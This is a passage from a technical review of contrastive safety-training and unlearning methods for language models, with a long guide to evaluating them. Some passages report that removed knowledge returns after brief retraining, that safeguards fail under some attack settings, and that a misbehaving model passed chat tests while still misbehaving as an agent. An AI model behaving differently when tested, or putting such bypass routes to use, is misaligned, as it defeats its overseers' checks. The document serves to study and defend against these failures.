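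The plots are weak evidence of merging, because they reduce thousands of dimensions to two, and groups that overlap in a plot may still be separate in the full space. Lu and colleagues sorted the states of harmful prompts and look-alikes into two clusters without using the labels, and the clusters matched the true groups less than 76% of the time at every layer. A classifier trained on the labels might do much better, so this result doesn't show that the groups are inseparable either.

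DCR and GOAL differ more in where they measure the loss than in which layers they train. DCR trains every layer up to the 13th or 15th, and its contrastive loss doesn't depend on the frozen layers above. GOAL trains layers 12 to 22 of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers and passes the gradient back to them through the frozen layers above, so its loss falls only if the separation persists to the final layer.

Chen and colleagues varied which layers they trained but kept the contrastive loss at the final layer. They measured average compliance on OKTest and CoCoNot.

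| Trained layers of Llama 2 7B | Compliance |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | 85.0 |
| 12–22 (GOAL) | 93.6 |
| 14–24 | 82.9 |
| 23–32 | 78.1 |
| 13 only | 75.0 |
| All | 93.1 |

Training the last ten layers did much worse than training the middle ones, even though the last ten are closest to the loss. Shifting the trained block up by two layers lowered the score by more than ten points, to below that of ordinary fine-tuning on layers 12 to 22. Such a large drop from a small shift suggests that layers 12 and 13 matter a lot, or that results vary considerably between runs. Neither team moved the contrastive loss to another layer while keeping everything else the same, so their results do not show which position works better.

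## Removing specified knowledge

A model that refuses a question may still know the answer. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, for instance because it comes from private or copyrighted text, or because it could help someone carry out an attack. The usual reference is a retrained model, which has gone through the same training without the forget set. An ideal unlearned model would behave exactly like it, but retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so researchers adjust the existing weights instead. (Chen and colleagues also call WPN an unlearning method, but they tested whether its answers were harmless, not whether the model had lost any knowledge.)

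### Suppression and removal

Most unlearning losses act on the model's output and make the forgotten answer less likely. Tang and Khanna argue that the knowledge can remain in the hidden states. Suppose one entry of a middle-layer state is 1 when a text concerns a certain author and 0 otherwise, and a later layer uses that entry to raise the scores of her book titles. Training can stop the model from naming her books by setting the later layer's weight on that entry to zero. The entry doesn't change, so a few training steps that restore the weight would bring the titles back.

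They tested this with SimNPO, an unlearning method that acts on the output. They used it to remove 400 questions and answers from a model with three billion parameters, then retrained the model on 40 of them. Within 32 steps, the average probability of the 400 answers had recovered 53% of the way to its original value. Because the 40 examples make up only a tenth of that average, most of the recovery must have come from information that SimNPO had left in the weights, or from general features of the answers, such as their style.

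### How CLReg works

Tang and Khanna's method, CLReg, adds a contrastive term to an existing unlearning loss. The term contrasts each forget text (the anchor) and its paraphrase or dropout copy (the positive) with retain texts (the negatives). At each training step, CLReg takes the last layer's hidden states and applies dropout to those of the anchors and positives, at random rates usually near 10% and never above 20%. It then mean-pools each text's states and computes each anchor's cosine similarity to its positive and to 32 negatives.

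For an anchor with similarity s⁺ to its positive and s⁻ to one negative, the loss is

−2τ log σ((s⁺ − s⁻)/τ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and τ is the temperature. This is the n-pair loss with a single negative, multiplied by 2τ, and the program averages it over all anchors and negatives. The factor of 2τ cancels the 1/τ that normally appears in the gradient, so the push on a pair never exceeds 2, whatever the temperature. Some runs used InfoNCE instead, and some also used retain texts as anchors.

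The full loss is

α × retain loss + γ × forget loss + λ × contrastive loss.

The first two terms come from the existing method, and λ is 1 in the main experiments. The contrastive term separates the forget texts from the retain texts so that the forget loss has less effect on the retain texts.

### The effect of one update

Let a, p and n be the unit vectors of the anchor, the positive and one negative. A gradient step adds k(p − n) to the anchor, where k is a small positive number. This changes the anchor's dot product with the negative by k(p·n − 1), which is below zero unless p and n are identical.

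Tang and Khanna conclude that the cosine similarity between the anchor and the negative must fall, but their proof doesn't rescale the moved anchor to length 1. With rescaling, the similarity can rise if the anchor starts close to the negative and far from its positive. It still falls if it started at zero or above and the positive is at least as close to the anchor as the negative is. Both conditions should usually hold for a paraphrase of the same text.

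With several negatives, the step pushes the anchor away from their weighted average, n̄, in which the negatives closest to the anchor count most. The anchor's dot product with this average falls only if

cos(p, n̄) < the length of n̄.

Suppose two equally weighted negatives are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. If the positive is (0.8, 0.6), its cosine similarity to the average is 0.99, so the condition fails. Because the positive lies between the two negatives, pulling the anchor toward it also pulls the anchor toward their average. In training, the condition held for 16,660 of 17,728 anchor updates, or 94%. The average cosine similarity was 0.34, and the average length was 0.56.

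In the analysis, only the anchor moves, whereas a real update also moves the positives and negatives. The observed separation of the two groups is stronger evidence. Tang and Khanna measured entanglement as the variance within the groups divided by the squared distances of their centres from the overall centre. Adding CLReg to SimNPO reduced entanglement from 20.2 to 5.9 on an eight-billion-parameter model.

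### Results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

TOFU consists of questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote about 200 fictitious authors. MUSE contains the Harry Potter books and the BBC articles described earlier. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test for hazardous knowledge, and Tang and Khanna used its cybersecurity part.

They combined several tests into a forget score, which runs from 0 for the model before unlearning to 1 for the retrained model. WMDP has no retrained model, so they used the 25% accuracy of random guessing as the target. The unlearning score is the harmonic mean of the forget score and a measure of retained ability, so it is low if either is low. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18.

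CLReg was added to five unlearning methods. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. NPO resembles DPO but uses only rejected answers, and SimNPO is a version of NPO without the frozen copy. UnDIAL trains the model toward its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to forget. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. The table gives unlearning scores without and with CLReg.

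| | TOFU, 8B model | TOFU, 3B model | MUSE Books | MUSE News | WMDP-cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.665 → 0.722 | 0.684 → 0.770 | 0.411 → 0.738 | 0.476 → 0.563 | 0.640 → 0.669 |
| UnDIAL | 0.701 → 0.722 | 0.617 → 0.634 | 0.361 → 0.481 | 0.507 → 0.511 | 0.456 → 0.464 |
| NPO | 0.742 → 0.766 | 0.686 → 0.727 | 0.432 → 0.464 | 0.526 → 0.534 | 0.551 → 0.584 |
| SimNPO | 0.774 → 0.813 | 0.713 → 0.787 | 0.740 → 0.749 | 0.461 → 0.572 | 0.633 → 0.674 |
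| PDU | 0.702 → 0.717 | 0.646 → 0.677 | 0.616 → 0.643 | 0.479 → 0.497 | 0.464 → 0.495 |

The score rose in all 25 cases. For SimNPO on the larger TOFU model, both parts of the score improved. The forget score rose from 0.911 to 0.972, and retained ability rose from 0.673 to 0.698. Tang and Khanna repeated the SimNPO comparison on the smaller model with three random seeds and found an average gain of 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003.

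The smallest gains are less certain because the table reports single runs. For TOFU and MUSE, Tang and Khanna also searched 20 combinations of temperature and loss form for each method with CLReg and reported the best, so a gain of less than 0.01 could come from that search.

UnDIAL's baseline had no retain loss, but Tang and Khanna gave this loss a weight of 0.1 when they added CLReg. UnDIAL then forgot less and retained more on both TOFU models, but the retain loss alone could explain these changes.

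### Costs of the contrastive term

On MUSE News, adding CLReg to SimNPO raised the forget score from 0.446 to 0.877 but lowered the retained-knowledge score from 0.478 to 0.424. It also moved the privacy score from −91, which indicates too little forgetting, to +89, which indicates too much. The privacy score compares how well an attacker can detect the forget texts in the unlearned model and in the retrained one, and it should be zero.

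A smaller λ can avoid much of this. With GradDiff on the same data, a λ of 0.3 raised the forget score from 0.552 to 0.693 and barely changed the retained knowledge score, from 0.467 to 0.466. With a λ of 2, the unlearning score was lower than with GradDiff alone.

The strength of the term also determines what the model writes when asked about forgotten material. Tang and Khanna rated the answers with a classifier that detects gibberish. They used SimNPO on the smaller TOFU model and started from public checkpoints, so the scores differ slightly from those in the main table.

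| λ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.868 | 0.887 | 0.781 | 0.585 | 0.481 |
| Share of the most repeated four-token sequence | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.228 | 0.474 | 0.618 |
| Unlearning score | 0.688 | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.780 |

At full strength, a single repeated sequence makes up nearly half of a typical answer. The forget score doesn't penalise this, because gibberish doesn't reproduce the forgotten answer. A λ of 0.3 gives about 80% of the gain in the unlearning score without the loss of coherence. The model didn't refuse at any setting, so a developer who wants it to say it doesn't know would have to train that response separately.

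CLReg's weaker setting, a λ of 0.3, can fail when removal requests arrive one after another. Over four successive removals of news articles, SimNPO's retained knowledge fell from 0.475 to 0.298. With CLReg at a λ of 1, it fell only from 0.423 to 0.410, but at 0.3 it fell to 0.061. Forgetting worsened at a λ of 1, where the forget score dropped from 0.839 to 0.604, while SimNPO's rose from 0.556 to 1.

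Training on TOFU took 34% to 49% longer for four of the five methods, mainly because the model had to process the paraphrases. For SimNPO on the larger model, the time rose from 175 to 249 seconds. UnDIAL took about 85% longer because the code needed another full pass through the model.

### Tests of the design

CLReg needs few negatives. Its unlearning score was 0.803 with one negative per anchor and 0.807 with 32, compared with 0.724 without CLReg. The same baseline scored 0.688 in other tests, so scores are comparable only within a test. Tang and Khanna suggest that the number of negatives, their difficulty and the temperature all adjust how strongly the loss pushes anchors away from negatives, and that the score is insensitive to this strength over the range they tried.

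Applying the loss to the last layer alone scored best. With SimNPO on the larger model, the score was 0.813 for the last layer, and 0.762, 0.788, 0.803 and 0.795 for settings that reached back 4, 7, 10 and 13 layers from the end. Scores didn't fall steadily as the settings reached further back, so they don't support a simple rule that later layers are better. If the other settings reused the temperature and loss form chosen for the last layer, the comparison was biased towards that layer.

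In another experiment, Tang and Khanna tested whether separation helps by itself or only as an extra training signal. They first trained for five epochs with the retain loss and CLReg but no forget loss, then removed CLReg and ran the ordinary method for ten epochs.

| Unlearning score | Ordinary method, 10 epochs | Ordinary method, 15 epochs | Separation first, then 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
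| SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
| NPO | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.704 |

Separating the groups first worked better than the ordinary method, even with equal training time. But the separation stage also removed some knowledge: before any forget loss was applied, a measure of how easily the model can complete an answer it is meant to forget from the opening words fell from 0.890 to 0.434. The second stage may have done better because the groups were easier to separate, or because some of the knowledge was already gone.

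### Relearning

Tang and Khanna used the 40-example attack described above to compare models with and without CLReg. They measured recovery at eight points over 64 steps and averaged the resulting curve to get a score, where 0 means no recovery and 1 means immediate full recovery.

| | Without CLReg | With CLReg |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, average of three seeds | 0.329 | 0.228 |
| GradDiff | 0.383 | 0.130 |
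| NPO | 0.068 | 0.077 |

CLReg slowed relearning for SimNPO and GradDiff. NPO hardly recovered with or without CLReg, so CLReg could not help much there. The averages give most weight to the first few steps, because measurements were taken after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and each interval counts equally. By the end of the attack, the curves with and without CLReg had converged. CLReg therefore delays recovery, but an attacker who can train the model for a minute or two longer gets the knowledge back.

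### Random directions and RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 together with WMDP, also acts on hidden states but contrasts nothing. It picks a random vector u and a length c, and trains the model to reduce

‖h − cu‖² on forget texts and α‖h − h₀‖² on retain texts,

where h is the trained model's state at a chosen layer and h₀ is the frozen copy's. Later layers then receive states that carry little usable information about the forget texts. Two newer methods replace the random target with a contrast against the frozen copy.

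| | Moves forget states toward | Moves them away from | Layer | Retention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLReg | A paraphrase or dropout copy | Retain texts | Last | The existing method's retain loss |
| RMU | A random vector | Nothing | An early layer, such as the 7th | Squared distance from the frozen states |
| FALCON | A random vector without the main directions | Frozen states of forget texts | One, usually early | Cosine similarity to the frozen states |
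| KUDA | Nothing | The frozen state of the same text | Last of a group of early layers | Euclidean distance from the frozen states |

### FALCON

*FALCON* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the mutual information between the forget and retain sets at every layer, which measures how much the hidden states of one set reveal about those of the other. It then trains only the layer with the lowest value, which was generally an early one in the models tested.

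The positive is a random vector with the main directions of the model's activations removed. The negatives are the frozen copy's states for forget texts, and the loss is InfoNCE with a temperature of 0.7. When the forget and retain gradients partly oppose each other, the program removes the part of the forget gradient that opposes the retain gradient. For example, if the retain gradient is (1, 0), a forget gradient of (−1, 2) becomes (0, 2).

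An ablation on Yi-6B-Chat, a six-billion-parameter chat model, tested each part. MMLU is the exam-question test used earlier. Lower scores on WMDP mean more forgetting.

| | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 27.5 | 60.3 |
| Squared-error loss instead of the contrastive loss | 50.7 | 61.4 |
| No gradient projection | 27.4 | 58.4 |
| Random vector as the positive | 27.6 | 57.6 |

The model scored 51.0 on WMDP before unlearning, so the squared-error version removed almost none of the knowledge. This is weaker evidence for contrast than it seems, because RMU also uses squared error and does remove knowledge, with a target length tuned for each model. Hu and colleagues do not say whether they retuned the squared-error version.

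Using a random vector as the positive produced the same forgetting but lowered the MMLU score by 2.7 points. The reason is unclear, because a random vector is already almost at right angles to any small set of directions. In 4,096 dimensions, removing ten directions from a random vector reduces its squared length by about 0.24% on average. The formula also allows a further transformation of the vector, which may matter more than removing the directions.

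FALCON removed ordinary knowledge of computer security along with the hazardous part. On Yi-6B-Chat, the MMLU score for computer security fell from 72 to 23, about the level of guessing. Scores also fell in other neighbouring subjects, from 47 to 31 in virology, 78 to 68 in high-school biology and 67 to 58 in professional medicine. This damage is hard to see in the average MMLU score, which fell only from 61.9 to 60.3.

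Hu and colleagues also searched for text prefixes that would make the model answer correctly again. For these tests, they had trained the model on each forget text individually to remove the knowledge more thoroughly. After up to 2,000 search steps, the biosecurity score had risen only from 27.7 to 28.9. The attack changes only the prompt, not the weights, so it doesn't test relearning.

### KUDA

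In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first locate the layers where the model retrieves facts. They add noise to a prompt so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restore the output of one component at a time and measure how far the correct answer's probability recovers. In their test of layer choice, they identified layers 6 to 9 this way. Training on layers 12 to 15 or 21 to 24 did not remove the knowledge effectively.

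This is consistent with the preference for the last layer in CLReg, because CLReg works alongside a loss that already acts on the output, while KUDA has to disrupt the answer by changing a state that later layers will use.

The forget loss is

−(2/β) log σ(β(1 − cos(h, h₀))),

where h and h₀ are the new and frozen states of the same forget text. Its push starts at 1. By the time the two states are at right angles, the push is still 0.95 if β is 0.1 but only 0.24 if β is 2, so a smaller β means stronger forgetting. Unlike circuit breaking, the loss doesn't stop at a right angle and keeps turning the state toward the opposite direction.

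KUDA protects retained knowledge mainly by restricting weight updates. It trains one weight matrix in each selected layer and records that matrix's inputs on the retain texts. If the second entry of those inputs were always zero, KUDA could change the weights that multiply it without affecting the matrix's output on any retain text. Real inputs have some component in nearly every direction, so KUDA allows changes in directions where the retain inputs have only small components.

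On MUSE News, the retained-knowledge score was 55.0 for the original model, 53.1 after KUDA and 39.0 after RMU. On questions about the forgotten articles, the model scored 0.3 after KUDA, while the model retrained without those articles scored 33.3. Fang and colleagues count any score below the retrained model's as complete forgetting, but a gap this large means KUDA also blocks answers that the model could have given from other knowledge.

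### Whether contrast beats a random direction

FALCON and KUDA both outperformed RMU overall on WMDP, but their margins depend on how well each team ran RMU.

| | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 63.7 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
| RMU, run by Hu and colleagues | 34.5 | 28.9 | 57.4 |
| FALCON | 26.7 | 25.3 | 57.4 |
| RMU, run by Fang and colleagues | 29.2 | 27.9 | 56.9 |
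| KUDA | 29.9 | 26.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 74.2 | 45.1 | 73.0 |
| RMU | 36.5 | 34.4 | 60.0 |
| KUDA | 28.4 | 26.2 | 68.9 |

KUDA and RMU performed almost equally on Zephyr. RMU did much worse on Qwen3, which Fang and colleagues attribute to differences in the model's design.

They also ran the most direct test, swapping the two forget losses while keeping the rest of the method fixed. For WMDP, they made the task harder by using harmless texts on neighbouring subjects as the retain set.

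| Forget loss and protection | WMDP | MMLU | Books, forgotten | Books, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, weighted retention term | 28.2 | 51.9 | 30.9 | 58.4 |
| KUDA, weighted retention term | 28.6 | 52.5 | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| RMU, restricted updates | 27.5 | 51.2 | 34.6 | 53.6 |
| KUDA, restricted updates | 27.4 | 55.5 | 32.5 | 63.1 |

With an ordinary retention term, moving states away from their old positions was no better than moving them toward a random vector, and on Books it was slightly worse on both measures. Moving them away had a clear advantage only with restricted updates, where it retained 4.3 points more on MMLU and 9.5 more on Books.

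The results for CLReg are also mixed. With CLReg, 14 of the 25 combinations of method and benchmark scored higher than RMU, compared with 6 without it. SimNPO beat RMU on both TOFU models and on Books even without CLReg, so its lead there doesn't come only from contrast. On WMDP-cyber, the best CLReg score was 0.674, compared with 0.677 in RMU's published results.

Contrast therefore has no proven general advantage over a random direction, though it can preserve more knowledge when the method also restricts its updates. Tang and Khanna did not test SimNPO with RMU's term in place of CLReg. That test would show whether CLReg's gains depend on moving forget texts away from retain texts or whether any large displacement would produce them.

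## Testing for changed behaviour and lost ability

Several questions about these methods remain open because nobody ran the control or test needed to answer them. A trainer can answer most of them for a new model by following these steps in order.

| Step | How a failure shows |
|---|---|
| Ask the untrained model the test prompts again | Its harmless rate rises without any training |
| Train a copy on the same good answers without the contrastive loss | The copy improves as much as the contrastive model |
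| Test held-out prompts and prompts the model already handled well | Only the training prompts improve, or good answers turn bad |
| Test harmless look-alikes and ordinary requests | The model refuses them too |
| Test written answers as well as multiple choice | Exam scores hold while worked answers break down |
| Read samples of the answers | "Harmless" answers turn out to be repetitive, blank or off the subject |
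| Compare the vectors with the answers | The vectors separate but the answers stay the same |
| Train briefly on related data | The old behaviour returns within a few steps |

### Resampling the untrained model

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much answers change on resampling by giving 876 harmful prompts to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each. The judge's label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Even when the models always chose the most likely token, the label changed across five runs for 5% to 12% of the prompts. Larsen attributes this to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent labels from the judge.

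Such changes distort the results when a trainer selects prompts by the untrained model's first answer, as Chen and colleagues did. Suppose 300 prompts out of 1,000 always draw a harmful answer, 300 never do, and 400 do so half the time. The first round produces about 500 harmful answers. If the trainer gives the same untrained model those 500 prompts again, it answers about 100 of them harmlessly, so its rate of harmless answers rises from 0% to 20%. On the other 500 prompts, the rate falls from 100% to 80%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

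*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) measured the effect on a benchmark that scores the same tasks with and without added "skills". Adding skills appeared to lower the score by 16.1 points among the cases that had scored highest without them. In fresh trials of the same cases, the score fell by 0.5 points.

The remedy is to select the prompts using one round of answers, then compare the models using new rounds of answers from both. One new answer per prompt may be too few. At the highest sampling temperature Larsen tried, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed 90% of the time with the label based on many samples, and using three answers raised this to about 95%.

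### A control without the contrast

WPN's tests lack a control, which would be a second copy of the model trained on the same good answers for the same number of updates with ordinary cross-entropy. Comparing with this copy instead of the original model can change the result considerably. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with either correct or subtly harmful answers, then tested it on unrelated harmful requests. The original model refused 87.1% of them, the model trained on correct advice 78.6%, and the model trained on harmful advice 62.3%. Training on harmful advice seems to have lowered the refusal rate by 24.8 percentage points when compared with the original model, but by 16.3 when compared with the control, the model trained on correct advice. The test had only 35 requests,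 so the gap between the original model and the control could be due to chance.

Kaplan also ran a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. On 180 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. A trainer who runs a null test first knows how large a difference to expect when the model has not changed.

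### Prompts outside the training set

The held-out prompts should include kinds of requests that are missing from the training set. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misbehaving model further safety training on chat-style prompts. The model then behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved on tasks where it acted as an agent.

Prompts that the model already handled well need a separate count, because new failures on them can partly offset improvements on other prompts. Suppose 100 of 500 prompts originally drew harmful answers. If training makes the answers to 60 of these harmless but the answers to 40 of the other 400 harmful, the number of harmful answers falls only from 100 to 80.

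A model that refuses everything has a perfect harmless rate, so the test should also include ordinary requests and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and were held out of training. Someone also has to check that the answers address the request, because a filter that searches for refusal phrases counts gibberish as compliance.

Tests of whether a safeguard can be bypassed should use several attack configurations. Simko and colleagues ran one type of attack on publicly released models in six configurations. With one configuration, RepBend failed on 20% of the requests and circuit breaking on 2%. With another, the rates were 2% and 12%, so which method looked safer depended on the configuration.

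### Written answers and multiple choice

Many multiple-choice tests only compare the probabilities a model gives to a few supplied answers. A written solution takes hundreds of token choices, and each one depends on the tokens before it. Suppose training leaves each token with a 0.5% chance of starting a run of nonsense. This would rarely affect a one-token choice, but only about 37% of 200-token solutions would finish intact. RepBend fits this pattern, with stable exam scores but broken mathematics answers.

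To test CLReg, Tang and Khanna compared SimNPO with and without the contrastive term on a model with three billion parameters. They used 13 measures of general ability, including written mathematics and programming. Eight scores were higher with the term. The largest fall was on HumanEval, where the share of the 164 programming problems solved dropped from 45.1% to 41.5%. Tang and Khanna conclude that the model kept its abilities, because no difference with a known standard error exceeded 1.2 standard errors.

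### Sampling error

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the test drew new questions and answers of the same kind. If a share *p* of *n* independent answers passes, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. For WPN's best harmless rate, 95.8% on 500 prompts, the standard error is 0.9 points and the margin 1.8, which gives a range from 94.0% to 97.6%. The margin doesn't cover errors by the judge, differences between training runs, or the fact that these were the training prompts.

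To compare two independent runs, the trainer adds the squares of their standard errors and takes the square root. After WPN training, GPT-Neo 125M's score on the 100 questions of COPA fell from 62 to 57. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.57 × 0.43/100) = 0.069,

or about 7 points. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 9, so this result alone is very weak evidence of lost ability. But Chen and colleagues tested six models, and five of them lost four or five points on COPA while the sixth stayed the same. Chance is a less likely explanation for that pattern than for any one of the falls.

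The same calculation weakens Tang and Khanna's conclusion about programming. Their HumanEval difference has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 7. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, because a test will detect a change of that size 80% of the time. For this comparison, the smallest detectable change is about 15 points, so the test would probably have missed a fall of 10.

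Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. The smallest change that Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, and several of the robustness tests by Simko and colleagues used only 41 requests. Rewording questions helps less than adding new ones, because answers to different versions of a question tend to agree. Kaplan's 180 questions covered 30 ideas, each worded six ways, so the analysis treats them as 30 independent items.

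### Paired comparisons

The formula for independent runs ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. An easy question that both get right, or a hard one that both get wrong, says nothing about which model is better. A paired comparison uses the change on each question, and its standard error is

√(L + G − (L − G)²/n)/n,

where *L* is the number of questions the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and *G* is the number that went the other way. Very different values of *L* and *G* could produce the same fall from 62 to 57.

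| Newly wrong | Newly right | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 19 | 6.5 |

Chen and colleagues give only the totals, so readers can't tell which case applies. Even five changes in the same direction would not be conclusive, because that would happen about 6% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes between error due to the choice of test questions and error due to random variation in the answers. Pairing reduces the first, and averaging several answers per question reduces the second. For two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval, Wang calculates how large a difference must be to be significant at the 5% level.

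| Comparison | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2–4 points |

Averaging can help even more when the models are closely related, as they are before and after a short fine-tune. Wang used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from randomness in the models' answers, so averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total error to about a quarter.

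To measure how much the results vary between training runs, the trainer has to repeat the training with different random seeds and score each resulting model. Collecting more answers from one model doesn't measure this variation.

### Averages over several benchmarks

If a model loses nine points on one of nine tests and nothing else changes, its average falls by only one point. Gains on other tests can cancel even that drop, as a gain on LAMBADA did for GPT-Neo after WPN training. Similarly, the overall score in Kaplan's preliminary run didn't move, although two of the seven kinds of behaviour covered had shifted clearly.

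Checking nine independent tests separately at the 5% level gives a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by nine, which gives 0.56%. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models by their MMLU scores and corrected for all 36 possible pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

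A trainer can also use a first run to find the tests whose scores seem to change, then measure them again with new questions. Kaplan did this for the two behaviours that had shifted. One had fallen by about 18 points at first but fell by 12 on the new questions, as one would expect when the largest effects are selected for retesting.

### Judges and answer extraction

Judge models can disagree about the same answers even when they receive the same instructions. Larsen's two judges used the same three labels and agreed on 89% of answers. Disagreement was much greater in Simko and colleagues' hardest test. On Llama 3 8B, trained with the triplet method and harder examples, the HarmBench judge found a harmful answer for 76% of requests and the StrongREJECT judge for 5%. The HarmBench judge seems to rely on an answer's opening words. Judges that accept blank space as harmless make the opposite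 error.

When the same judge scores a model before and after a change, the judge's errors only partly cancel, although Kaplan argues that they largely do. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. If the true harmful rate falls from 50% to 10%, the measured rate falls from 47.5% to 13.5%, a drop of 34 percentage points instead of 40. The error grows if training also changes the judge's accuracy, for example by making the model produce broken text that the judge often misclassifies.

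A judge can be consistent but inaccurate. Kaplan's judge scored 600 answers twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time, but it also consistently assigned a position to answers based on a misunderstanding of the question. To find such errors, two reviewers labelled a sample of 60 answers without seeing the judge's labels.

Simple scoring rules can fail too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) asked models to give their choice on a separate line, but its scorer used the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. A model that gave the right answer and then explained why the others were wrong could lose the point. On one test, this error gave the fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 points. Contrastive training can also change the length and format of answers, so a trainer should recheck the scorer afterwards.

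Reading samples is the most direct check. If 3% of the answers have a particular fault, a random sample of 100 will include at least one faulty answer about 95% of the time. It also helps to read the shortest, longest and most repetitive answers, and those on which two judges disagree. These are best read without knowing which model wrote them.

### Perplexity and repetition

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative log-probability of the tokens. Once a text has repeated a word several times, another repetition is easy to predict and lowers the average. Suppose a response begins with ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, and then repeats one token 90 times at a probability of 0.99. The first ten tokens have a perplexity of 10, but the whole response has a perplexity of 1.27, so it would look far more fluent if judged by perplexity.

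Chen and colleagues gave blank answers a fixed value, but they used BERT to measure all other answers, including those with other kinds of repetition. BERT is designed to use the words on both sides of a gap, so repeated words would still be easy for it to predict.

Perplexity on real text avoids the problem because people wrote the text, but it measures how well the model predicts existing text rather than what it generates. Trainers can count repetition in generated text directly. When Tang and Khanna applied CLReg at full strength, the share of distinct tokens in answers about forgotten material fell from 0.93 to 0.38.

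### Comparing the vectors with the answers

The trainer should measure the contrastive loss and the model's answers on the same held-out prompts. If the loss falls on these prompts but the answers stay the same, the vectors have probably moved in directions that barely affect the output. If the loss falls only on the training texts, the separation hasn't generalised.

Models that reason before answering need this comparison with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan varied the share of harmful advice in the medical training data and measured how far Qwen3.5-9B's hidden states moved along directions linked to traits such as sycophancy. The states moved steadily as the share grew, but with reasoning on, the answers hardly changed until the share reached 90%. The table shows the change in the share of well-behaved answers on the resources-and-influence questions, in percentage points relative to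 the model trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −42.9 |

Kaplan used ordinary fine-tuning to cause harmful changes, so the result doesn't measure the effects of contrastive training. But it does show that a change in the hidden states can be nearly invisible in one mode and large in the other.

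### Brief retraining

The last test is to train the model for a few dozen steps on a small sample of related data and see whether the old behaviour returns. For unlearning, the trainer takes the sample from the forget set and tests the model only on the rest of that set. In a test like Tang and Khanna's, with a sample of 40 examples from a forget set of 400, the trainer tests the model on the other 360.

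The trainer should give the same sample to a model that never learned the material. If that model improves as fast as the unlearned model, both may just be learning the style of the answers. If the unlearned model improves much faster, it probably still held some of the knowledge.

Harmless data can serve the same purpose for safety training. Kaplan cites a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on only harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. The comparison model has ordinary safety training and goes through the same extra fine-tuning steps.

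A model that gives garbled answers before this test may still have the knowledge. In Tang and Khanna's runs, the model with the most garbled answers (contrastive weight 2) had a recovery score of 0.251, compared with 0.212 for the model with the most coherent answers (weight 0.3). A lower score means slower relearning, so the model with the most garbled answers relearned faster. Each figure comes from a single run.
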